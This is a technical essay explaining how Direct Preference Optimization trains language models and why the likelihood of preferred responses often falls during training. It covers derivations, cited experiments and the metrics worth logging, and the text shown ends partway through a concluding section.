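# Why off-policy Direct Preference Optimization can lower the likelihood of preferred responses

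## How DPO learns from pairs of responses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score responses, then train the language model by trial and error to earn high scores. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function, a formula whose value training reduces. This is meant to make the better responses more likely, but their probability often falls as training proceeds. Understanding how that can happen requires a detailed look at the loss and its gradient.

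### The probability of a response

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

where V is the size of the vocabulary. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always add up to one, so no token can gain probability unless others lose it. The derivatives show how the trade works. To raise log p_i, a training step moves that token's own logit up in proportion to 1 − p_i, and moves every other logit down in proportion to that other token's probability. A step that lowers log p_i does the reverse.

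The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) · π(y_2 | x, y_1) · π(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) · …

The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The training program can find the probability of a response y, whether or not the model wrote it, by feeding the model the finished text and reading off the probability of each next token. This works for any text, including text the model would practically never produce.

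These products get very small. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Researchers therefore use the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum (here −139) and keeps the numbers in a range computers handle well. If the log-probability of a 200-token response drops by 10, the response becomes about 22,000 times less likely, even though each token's probability falls by only about 5% on average.

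### From imitation to comparison

DPO usually starts from a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given responses by raising their log-probability. Developers then make two copies of this model. One copy, the policy, continues to train. The other, the reference model π_ref, stays frozen and is used to measure how far the policy has moved. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open model of the same name, DPO is the second of three stages, after SFT and before reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scoring. Other developers do this reinforcement learning before DPO.

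A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y+ and a rejected response y−. To connect such judgements with numbers, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of y+ winning the comparison depends on the difference in reward:

P(y+ beats y−) = σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

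Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

### Deriving the loss

RLHF has an objective with two terms. The policy should earn a high average reward, and it should not drift far from the reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise, and the constant β sets how heavily it is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues derive a loss on pairs of responses from this objective in four steps.

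First they solve for the best policy. Dividing the objective by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

The denominator is the reference model's distribution, reweighted so that responses with high reward count for more. It does not add up to one over all responses, so they divide it by its own sum, Z(x). What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and this reweighted distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot change. A KL divergence reaches its minimum when the two distributions coincide, and so the best policy is

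π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This formula is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to compute. The second step is to take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The third step is to put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and it cancels in the difference. Finally, they put the trainable policy π in the place of π_best and look for the parameters under which the recorded judgements are most probable. For one pair, that means minimising

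L = −log σ(β · m)

m = log(π(y+ | x) / π_ref(y+ | x)) − log(π(y− | x) / π_ref(y− | x))

The margin m is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, both measured relative to the reference model. Some papers include β in the margin. The training loss is the average of L over all pairs.

The algebra is exact, but it doesn't describe how training reaches the optimum. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, point out that the various preference methods share the same ideal policy in theory, and that reaching it would take full coverage of the possible responses and unlimited computation. A real training run has a finite set of pairs and often goes through them only once.

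### The implicit reward and the role of β

The expression β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward. It is positive when the policy makes a response more likely than the reference model does, and negative when the policy makes it less likely. Wolfe writes in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* that DPO does train a reward model, contrary to a common belief. He says it does so in the usual way, and the only difference is that the reward model and the policy are the same network.

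When training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward and every margin is zero. The loss on each pair is therefore log 2, or about 0.69.

The constant β determines how much the policy's probabilities must change to represent a given preference. To represent a 73% chance that y+ wins, the policy needs β · m = 1. This requires a margin of 10 at β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, and a margin of 2 at β = 0.5, their setting for a summarisation task. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β lets it move further away but risks over-optimising.

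Values of β are not always comparable between projects. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, reports β = 25 for one DPO run. The loss for that run normalises log-probabilities by response length, so this β is not as large as it looks. If both responses have 250 tokens, 25 times the average per token equals 0.1 times the sum.

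### The two parts of the gradient

Training changes the parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The reference model is frozen and drops out of the derivative. Since the derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), the gradient for one pair is

∇L = −β (1 − σ(β · m)) · ( ∇log π(y+ | x) − ∇log π(y− | x) )

A step against this gradient has two parts. The first raises the log-probability of y+ and is the same update that SFT on y+ would make, apart from its size. The second lowers the log-probability of the rejected response, y−, reversing the direction of an SFT update on it. This second part is the negative gradient, which fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lacks. Tajwar and colleagues use the term for any method that multiplies the gradient of a response's likelihood by a negative coefficient, and they include DPO and the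 main reinforcement learning methods.

Both parts carry the same weight, β(1 − σ(β · m)), which depends on the margin. At β = 0.1 it develops as follows:

| Margin m | Predicted chance that y+ wins | Loss | Weight on both parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.027 |
| 30 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly get the largest updates, and pairs it already separates well get small ones, though the weight never quite reaches zero. A larger β makes updates stronger at the start but negligible at a smaller margin. At β = 0.5, the weight is 0.25 for a margin of zero and nearly zero for a margin of 30.

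This weighting matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without it, only raising log π(y+ | x) and lowering log π(y− | x). On summarisation prompts, the model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" until the end. They attributed this to lowering likelihood without constraint.

One part of the gradient would raise the likelihood of y+ and the other would lower that of y−, if each acted alone and the step were small. But both parts change the same parameters at once, so a step may not have both effects. The weight depends only on the margin between the responses, not on either response's log-probability separately.

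### Who wrote the responses

The loss has the same form no matter who wrote the two responses, but who wrote them often makes a large difference to how probable they are under the policy at the start of training.

Off-policy data are pairs of responses written by people or by models other than the one being trained. In *Olmo 3*, for example, the developers built pairs from 200,000 prompts to train the reasoning version of the model. They generated each preferred response with Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and each rejected response with the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. They had found that further SFT on the larger model's responses made Olmo worse, whereas training on the contrast between good and poor responses still improved it. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, used pairs from the same Olmo project, also written by the two Qwen models, to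 train a model from the chip maker AMD.

On-policy data are pairs sampled from the model being trained. Xu and colleagues used such pairs to train the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, in the Apertus 1.5 family, released in 2026. For each batch of 256 prompts, the current policy wrote 12 responses per prompt, and a second model scored them for helpfulness. The best and worst responses to each prompt formed a pair, and the DPO loss on these pairs updated the policy before it wrote responses for the next batch. On the 70-billion-parameter version, this procedure alone led to short and brittle responses, so the team first ran ordinary DPO on a fixed set of off-policy pairs written by 24 other models. Over the whole preference stage, the average score on the team's development benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the small model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the large one.

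Many projects fall between on-policy and off-policy training. In the original recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the SFT model writes both responses, people label them, and the set then stays fixed. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process in which developers sampled responses to writing prompts, scored them with a reward model, and trained for one pass over the finished set. Such pairs are on-policy only for the first update, because the policy then changes while the data stay fixed. As training continues, the model that wrote the responses becomes an increasingly outdated version of the one being trained. *SAIL* (2026) describes the same growing gap between a changing model and static preference data in image generation.

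Papers also distinguish offline from online training, which differs slightly from the distinction between off-policy and on-policy. *BPO* (2024) defines offline training as using a static dataset collected beforehand, and online training as adding new samples from intermediate versions of the model. By its definitions, online training is on-policy only if the samples always come from the same distribution as the policy being trained. Others use "on-policy" more loosely. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, call their procedure on-policy although it collects data in batches, with a new batch after each model update.

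Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain how off-policy pairs affect the gradient. Responses that the policy sampled itself tend to have a fairly high probability under it. In off-policy pairs, both the preferred and the rejected response are likely to have low probability under the policy, so the negative gradient often pushes down a response that was already improbable. Rafailov and colleagues partly addressed the mismatch from the start. If the model that wrote the pairs was not available, they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses, so that the reference model began closer to the data.

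## What is observed during training

When a model trains with DPO, the preferred responses often end up less likely than they were at the start. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and gave it a formal definition. Suppose that training on N preference pairs has reduced the loss. Likelihood displacement has occurred if

(1/N) · Σ log π_after(y+ | x) < (1/N) · Σ log π_before(y+ | x)

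where π_before and π_after are the model before and after training, and the sum runs over all pairs in the training set. In words, the average log-probability of the preferred responses has gone down even though the loss improved. The same comparison for one pair determines whether displacement has occurred for that pair.

The definition doesn't include the rejected responses, which usually lose even more probability than the preferred ones, so the margin still grows. There is no minimum size, so an average fall of 0.06 counts, as does one of 12. Harmless falls count too. Razin and colleagues call a fall benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. The definition also covers losses other than DPO, as long as they depend on the two responses only through the difference between their log-probabilities.

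In DPO, π_before is the reference model, so likelihood displacement means that the average implicit reward of the preferred responses is below zero when training ends. Common training software records this average, so displacement is easy to check for.

### The first reports

*Smaug*, which Arka Pal and colleagues released in February 2024, is the earliest paper that later work cites for the drop in the likelihood of preferred responses. According to the summary in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), they attributed the drop to pairs whose two responses are similar and found that DPO tended to make models worse at maths and reasoning.

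Two months later, in *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) credited Pal's team and plotted the effect for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as it learned to summarise Reddit posts. After SFT, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the rejected responses declined during DPO, while the margin between them increased. When they skipped SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the preferred responses' implicit reward stayed above zero. They argued that the decline is expected if the reference model has already gone through SFT on the preferred responses.

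Also in April 2024, Pang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, found the same fall in a much larger model, Llama-2-70B-Chat. They trained it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The model generated 30 solutions to each problem, and the team paired solutions that reached the correct answer with solutions that didn't. Under plain DPO, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell during training. It fell further if the model had first been trained with SFT on those solutions. The margin kept growing in both cases.

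Nearly all the pairs in this experiment came from the model itself (the team added one human-written solution per problem, in case the model had found none), so the fall in likelihood doesn't require off-policy data. Plain DPO still raised the model's accuracy on test problems from 55.6% to 61.8%, but accuracy reached 73.1% when the loss included a term that rewards high probability for the preferred solutions.

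Razin and colleagues cite three more papers from 2024 that observed the fall in likelihood, including the one by Tajwar and colleagues. By the end of that year, it was a familiar feature of DPO and had a name, likelihood displacement.

### On new prompts and over several epochs

To check whether the fall was specific to the training pairs, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, compared the log-probabilities that Llama 3-8B gave to test-set responses after SFT and again after DPO. Before DPO, most responses, both preferred and rejected, had log-probabilities near the top of the range. After DPO, far fewer did, and the average fell for both kinds. So the model had learned to give less probability to responses of this sort in general, including unseen ones.

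An average can also hide many increases and decreases in the likelihood of individual responses. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tracked each preferred response separately. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs, or passes through the data, on the TL;DR dataset, which pairs each Reddit post with a better and a worse summary. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. After every epoch, they compared the probability of each of the roughly 92,900 preferred summaries with its probability under the reference model. They repeated the analysis with a much smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from various language models.

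| Of the preferred responses that lost probability in epoch 1, the share that kept losing it | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TL;DR | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| in epoch 2 | 99.99% | 93.72% |
| in epochs 2 and 3 | 99.74% | 39.99% |
| in epochs 2, 3 and 4 | 99.63% | 35.57% |

In the Llama run, a preferred summary that started to lose probability almost never recovered any of it in a later epoch. In the Qwen run, nearly two thirds of the responses whose probability fell at first had at least one epoch in which it didn't fall further. The monotonic decline in the Llama run is therefore a result for one model and dataset, and doesn't hold for DPO in general.

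The percentages also exclude every response that didn't lose probability in the first epoch. Many DPO runs stop after one epoch, so for them the later rows describe what would happen if training continued. I suspect the low β in the Llama run, 0.01, contributed to the persistence. At that setting, the policy needs a margin of 100 to represent a 73% preference, so the updates weaken only after the probabilities have moved very far.

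### How large the fall is

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, ran plain DPO on Pythia-410M after SFT, using about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected reply. After five epochs at β = 0.1, the log-probability of the preferred responses had fallen by 11.90 on average and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, so the margin grew by 14.45. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85, consistent with a pattern that Ren and Sutherland had described.

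A fall of 11.90 in log-likelihood makes a whole response exp(11.90), or roughly 150,000, times less likely. The rejected responses became about 280 billion times less likely, and the most likely output became about 350 times more likely.

The same changes look small per token. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, a fall of 11.90 in log-likelihood lowers each token's probability by about 11%, for example from 0.50 to 0.44. The factor of 150,000 applies to one exact string, which the model would almost never have produced anyway. The per-token figure better reflects how much the model's next-word predictions have changed along that string.

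The paper's average for preferred responses includes reworded and reformatted versions of each response as well as the original, so the fall reflects more than the loss of one particular wording. Its exact size is less certain. In a separate test with the same model and the same stated amount of training, Mouiche and Bahi report a fall of 4.84 for plain DPO, which would be a factor of about 130 rather than 150,000. They do not explain the difference.

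The size also varies a great deal between models. On the same dataset, they found:

| Model | Change for preferred responses | Change for rejected responses | Growth in margin | Predicted chance that y+ wins, at that margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | 81% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 | 4.21 | 60% |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 | 0.82 | 52% |

Displacement is common under DPO, but it doesn't happen in every run. On UltraFeedback, the log-likelihood of preferred responses fell by 7.33 with Pythia-410M but rose by 1.13 with LLaMA-7B. However, LLaMA-7B had barely learned the preferences. Its margin corresponds to a 52% chance that the preferred response wins, against 50% before training. A model that has changed so little can't have displaced much probability, so it makes sense to read any fall alongside the margin that came with it.

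### Which curves to log

The loss alone does not reveal any of this, because it depends only on the margin between the two responses. For a pair with the average margin in the Pythia run, 14.45, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.21, which looks like successful training. The loss would be the same if the preferred response had gained 5.00 and the rejected one had lost 9.45.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* contains an extreme example. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records the average log-probabilities while GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, trains on just 100 pairs from Anthropic-HH for 1,000 epochs:

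| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The last column improves more than tenfold. Over the same period, the likelihood of the preferred responses falls by 61 log units, which is visible only in their own column. No practical run would repeat so few pairs so many times, but the table shows how a growing gap between preferred and rejected responses can hide a steady fall in the likelihood of the preferred ones.

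Preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, also does not show whether preferred responses have become more likely. As *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, both responses may lose probability even when their ratio changes in the preferred direction. A model could therefore reach 100% accuracy while every preferred response became less likely.

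Training logs usually include the curves needed to spot a drop in the likelihood of preferred responses. TRL, a widely used open-source library, logs the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately, along with their implicit rewards, the margin and the accuracy. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, warns that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than by making preferred ones more likely.

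Of these curves, the implicit reward of the preferred responses is the most direct test for displacement, which makes it negative. Because it is measured relative to the reference model, it also doesn't jump merely because one batch has longer responses than the next. However, it is scaled by β, so it must be divided by β to give the change in log units. In the Pythia run, where β = 0.1, the fall of 11.90 would appear as a reward of −1.19. At β = 0.01, the same fall would appear as −0.12.

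How to read the raw log-probabilities depends on whether the software sums or averages them over tokens. Values in the hundreds, like those for GPT-2 Medium, are sums. Values around −1 are probably averages per token. A fall of 11.90 in the sum over 200 tokens is a fall of only 0.06 in the average, which is easy to overlook on a plot.

Comparing only the first and last values can also mislead, because the curve can change direction. In a small simulation in *3D-Properties* (2024), the preferred responses gain probability early in training and lose it later, so displacement would appear only in a longer run. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), adding an SFT term to the loss largely prevents the fall by the end of training, but the probability still dips temporarily before then.

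The same curves on held-out pairs show whether the fall extends beyond the training set, but none of these curves shows which outputs gained the probability. To find out, Mouiche and Bahi scored a fixed collection of texts before and after training, including paraphrases of both responses, replies to other prompts and scrambled sentences. They tracked the model's most likely output separately. TRL's standard metrics include the entropy of the next-token predictions, which measures how spread out they are. A drop in entropy can indicate that probability is concentrating on fewer tokens, but it doesn't show which ones.

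## What the DPO loss leaves open

The preferred response can lose probability under the DPO loss, because the loss stays the same when the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses rise or fall by the same amount.

Take β = 0.1 and a pair in which the reference model gives each response a log-probability of −100. At the start, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693. Each of the following end points has a margin of 20, and therefore a loss of log(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.127:

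| Log-probability of y+ | Log-probability of y− | The preferred response has become | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| just below 0 | −20 | 3 × 10⁴³ times more likely | 0.127 |
| −90 | −110 | 22,000 times more likely | 0.127 |
| −110 | −130 | 22,000 times less likely | 0.127 |
| −1,000 | −1,020 | 7 × 10³⁹⁰ times less likely | 0.127 |

The weight on the two parts of the gradient is also 0.012 in every row. A policy that has reached −110 and −130 therefore gets no extra push back towards −90 and −110. The pair can rise only so far, because probabilities can't exceed one, but it can fall without limit.

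### One equation for two probabilities

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as underspecified. They treat DPO as a classifier that has to tell the better response from the worse one, and they give it a target slightly below certainty, 1 − ε. The loss then reaches its minimum whenever

π(y+ | x) = η · π(y− | x)

where η is a constant that depends on ε, β and the reference model. This is one equation for two unknown probabilities. In their example, the reference probabilities are 0.02 for y+ and 0.01 for y−, and η is 20. The values 0.4 and 0.02 solve the equation, although the rejected response has doubled in probability. So do 0.002 and 0.0001, where both responses have become less likely.

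Ordinary DPO trains the model toward full certainty that the preferred response is better, so its loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. Asadi and colleagues argue that this makes little difference in practice because developers stop training early. But wherever they stop, the final margin does not determine how probable either response is.

The RLHF objective, from which the DPO loss is derived, has a best policy that assigns a definite probability to every response, with the term Z(x) setting the overall level. The DPO loss doesn't determine that level, because Z(x) cancels. Comparisons covering all possible responses would determine it, because the probabilities must add up to one.

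Suppose a model has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Set β = 1, and suppose that A beats B in 75% of comparisons. Any policy that makes A three times as likely as B fits these data perfectly. The probabilities could be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, or they could be 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, which makes A much less likely than it was under the reference. If the data also contain comparisons in which B and C tie, then C must stay half as likely as B, and only one policy fits, with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. A real preference dataset typically has only two responses per prompt, out of an astronomical number of possible texts. The comparisons don't determine how much probability the other texts receive, just as they don't determine C's probability in the example without ties.

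*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) proves that the same gap exists. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers most often associate with RLHF. Every policy that is optimal for PPO with a learned reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not optimal for PPO. In the paper's counter-example, the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the policy's probabilities for the preferred and the rejected action. This loss is minimised when b is zero, however small a is.

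A separate reward model has a similar freedom, but it is harmless. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the reward model's loss nor the best policy, which depends only on differences in reward. In DPO, the rewards are log-probabilities, so lowering them by 5 for both the preferred and the rejected response moves probability from that pair to other responses.

### When the reference model already fits the preferred responses

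The loss permits a fall, but that alone is no reason to expect one. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues offer such a reason for models that have gone through SFT on the preferred responses. They start from the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the reference model:

E_ref[ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) ] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is the definition of the KL divergence with the sign reversed. It can't be positive, because the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average, and the average ratio is

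Σ π_ref(y | x) · π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) = 1

whose logarithm is zero. For instance, let the reference model give three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let training change these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first response has gained, but the average log-ratio, weighted by the reference probabilities, is −0.09. Any change to the model makes its old responses less likely on average in this sense.

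Rafailov and colleagues extend this result to preferred responses by adding the condition that the reference model's distribution is also the distribution of preferred responses. The average implicit reward of preferred responses then equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and becomes negative with any change to the policy.

If SFT has already fit the preferred responses perfectly, their average log-probability is at its maximum, and any further training that changes the model can only lower it, whether the loss is DPO or another.

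However, the condition rarely holds. In many projects, both responses come from the reference model, so the preferred ones are a selection from its output and have a different distribution. SFT on the preferred responses brings the model closer to their distribution but is not guaranteed to reproduce it exactly. Taken literally, the condition would require the reference model to give the preferred response a probability of one when the training set has only one per prompt. In the worked example, that probability is exp(−100). The likelihood of preferred responses also falls when the condition clearly fails, as with the maths solutions that Pang and colleagues sampled from their own model.

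A more general version of the equation shows how much a partial match matters. If p+ is the distribution of preferred responses, then

average change in log π(y+ | x) = KL(p+ ‖ π_ref) − KL(p+ ‖ π)

The first term on the right is the mismatch between the preferred responses and the reference model before DPO, and the second is the mismatch after DPO. Since the second term can't be negative, the average can rise by at most the initial mismatch. SFT on the preferred responses shrinks that mismatch, which leaves the average less room to rise. This limit applies to the whole distribution, and a model can exceed it on a finite training set by memorising.

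That fits what Pang's team and Rafailov's team observed when SFT came first, which made the fall larger or produced one where there had been none. Rafailov's team found the same contrast when a related method, Contrastive Preference Learning, was used to train a robot to pick objects from a bin. Without SFT, the implicit rewards increased. These experiments compare SFT with no SFT, so they don't establish that longer SFT makes the fall steadily worse. The equation suggests it could, until the fit stops improving.

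If the pairs are off-policy, with preferred responses written by other models, and the policy has had no SFT on those responses, the initial mismatch is large. The equation then allows the average to rise a lot, so the KL argument gives no reason to expect a fall.

In on-policy pairs, both responses are random draws from the reference model, so the preferred and rejected responses pooled together follow its distribution. The average change in log-likelihood for preferred responses plus the average change for rejected ones must therefore equal −2 · KL(π_ref ‖ π). The average for preferred responses can still rise, but only if the average for rejected ones falls by more.

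### A penalty that covers only the responses in the data

The KL term in the RLHF objective penalises drift over all possible responses. Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective without this protection:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), summed only over y in S

S contains the responses to prompt x that appear in the dataset, usually just y+ and y−. The average reward still covers every response the policy might give, but the penalty now covers only those in S.

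The derivation is short. Both y+ and y− have some probability under the best policy, so moving a tiny amount from one to the other can't improve the objective. The derivative of the objective must therefore be the same for both:

r(x, y+) − β · log(π(y+ | x) / π_ref(y+ | x)) − β = r(x, y−) − β · log(π(y− | x) / π_ref(y− | x)) − β

Rearranging gives r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) = β · m, and substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss. The calculation involves only the two responses in the pair, so the loss is the same whether or not the objective penalises changes to the probabilities of other responses.

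The best policy under this second objective can lower the preferred response's probability. Let t be π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), the factor by which a response's probability has changed. Each response in S adds β · π_ref(y | x) · t log t to the penalty. This term is zero at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged, and reaches its minimum, which is negative, at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. With the full KL divergence, a policy can't reduce the total penalty below zero this way, because the probability taken from one response goes to others, whose terms increase by at least as much. Here, responses outside S have no such terms, so moving probability to them can make the total penalty negative.

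Suppose some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as y+. If y+ has more than 1/e of its reference probability, the policy can move the excess to that other response. The average reward doesn't fall, and the penalty shrinks, so the policy wasn't optimal. The same reasoning applies to y−. At the optimum, the log-probability of each response is therefore at least one unit below its reference value. Pipano and colleagues credit Asadi's team with a similar result for DPO and extend it to a broad family of penalties.

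The paper calls the assumption about the unseen response mild, since the dataset contains only two of all the possible responses to a prompt. That seems fair, because even a very good answer usually has some rewording that a judge would like at least as much.

The loss can be much larger than one unit. Pipano and colleagues also solve for the optimum, and for pairs as improbable as the one in the worked example, their solution amounts to

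change in log π(y | x) = −1 − (r_best − r(x, y)) / β

where r_best is the highest reward of any response outside the dataset. At β = 0.1, if y+ falls short of r_best by 0.9 and y− by 2.9, the changes are −10 and −30. This is exactly the path from −100 and −100 to −110 and −130.

But the result describes an optimum where, among all the responses outside the dataset, only those with the highest reward keep any probability. No real run comes close to that, since a large network is fine-tuned for only an epoch or so. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out the behaviour of the optimiser. Some runs don't satisfy the bound at all. In Mouiche and Bahi's runs with LLaMA-7B, for example, preferred responses lost almost no probability or even gained some. The in-sample penalty can't be the whole cause, since preferred responses still lose some probability under SquaredPO, a loss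 that Pipano's team designed to avoid this result.

A fall in the preferred response's likelihood also does not prove that the policy has departed from the intended objective. Under the full RLHF objective, the best policy changes log π(y+ | x) by r(x, y+)/β − log Z(x), which can be negative. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses have a reward of 1, nearly all the others have a reward of 0, and the preferred response in the data has a reward of 0.3. With β = 0.1, log Z(x) is about 5.4, so the preferred response's log-probability should fall by 2.4, making it 11 times less likely. This response is much better than average, but the optimal policy moves most of the probability to the best 1%. Unlike the DPO loss, the full objective has a KL penalty that also limits how far those other responses can rise.

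### The ratio of the gradients

In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) analyze the gradient of the DPO loss rather than its optimum. They argue that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. *3D-Properties* develops this idea further.

The ratio follows from the chain rule. Let w = β(1 − σ(β · m)), the weight on both parts of the gradient. The derivative of the loss is −w with respect to log π(y+ | x) and +w with respect to log π(y− | x). Since the derivative of log π is 1/π, the derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves are

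∂L/∂π(y+ | x) = −w / π(y+ | x)

∂L/∂π(y− | x) = w / π(y− | x)

The DPO loss is π(y+ | x) / π(y− | x) times as sensitive to the probability of y− as to that of y+, so it is more sensitive to y− once y− is the less likely response. With log-probabilities of −110 for y+ and −130 for y−, the factor is exp(20), or about 485 million. Feng and colleagues measure both probabilities relative to the reference model, so their factor always starts training at 1 and then grows with the margin.

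*3D-Properties* also finds that, for β below 1, as π(y− | x) approaches zero, the derivative with respect to π(y− | x) grows without limit while the derivative with respect to π(y+ | x) shrinks to zero. The paper concludes that DPO gradually stops steering the preferred response and only suppresses the rejected one. In a run on maths problems, the measured gradient for rejected responses did grow, while the gradient for preferred responses hardly changed.

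The algebra is right, but I don't think it explains the fall in the preferred response's likelihood. An optimiser adjusts the network's parameters, which determine the logits, rather than adjusting π(y− | x) directly. The derivative of a token's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), and the factor p cancels the division by a tiny probability. In terms of log-probability, both responses always have the same weight, w, so the push on y− never outweighs the push on y+.

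*3D-Properties* concedes most of this in an appendix. It finds that the gradients for the two responses are on the same scale at the level of single tokens. It maintains that the imbalance still matters for whole sequences, but doesn't derive how.

The paper also relies on unequal gradients when it compares DPO with reward models. A reward model's loss has equal and opposite derivatives with respect to its two rewards, and so does DPO's loss with respect to its two implicit rewards. The paper takes this property as a sign that reward models avoid the problem, but it finds a contrast with DPO only because it differentiates DPO's loss with respect to probabilities instead of rewards.

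The ratio also doesn't determine whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely. It is still exp(20) at log-probabilities of −90 and −110, where the preferred response has gained probability. Feng and colleagues assume in their argument that the preferred response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. They conclude that its probability rises slowly, not that it falls, and they didn't test this conclusion in experiments.

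*3D-Properties* needs a further assumption to explain why the preferred response's likelihood actually falls. It assumes that the preferred and rejected responses often share tokens and patterns, so lowering the likelihood of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one. Its small simulation has four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appear in the preference pairs. When the preferred responses become less likely late in training, those two become more likely. But a single small network produces all ten probabilities, so the simulation can't separate the effect of the gradient ratio from that of shared parameters.

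### What the loss permits and what it predicts

The DPO loss allows the preferred response's log-probability to fall by any amount, but the loss alone would push it up. If training could adjust the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses independently, every gradient step would raise the first and lower the second by the same amount, and the worked example would end at −90 and −110.

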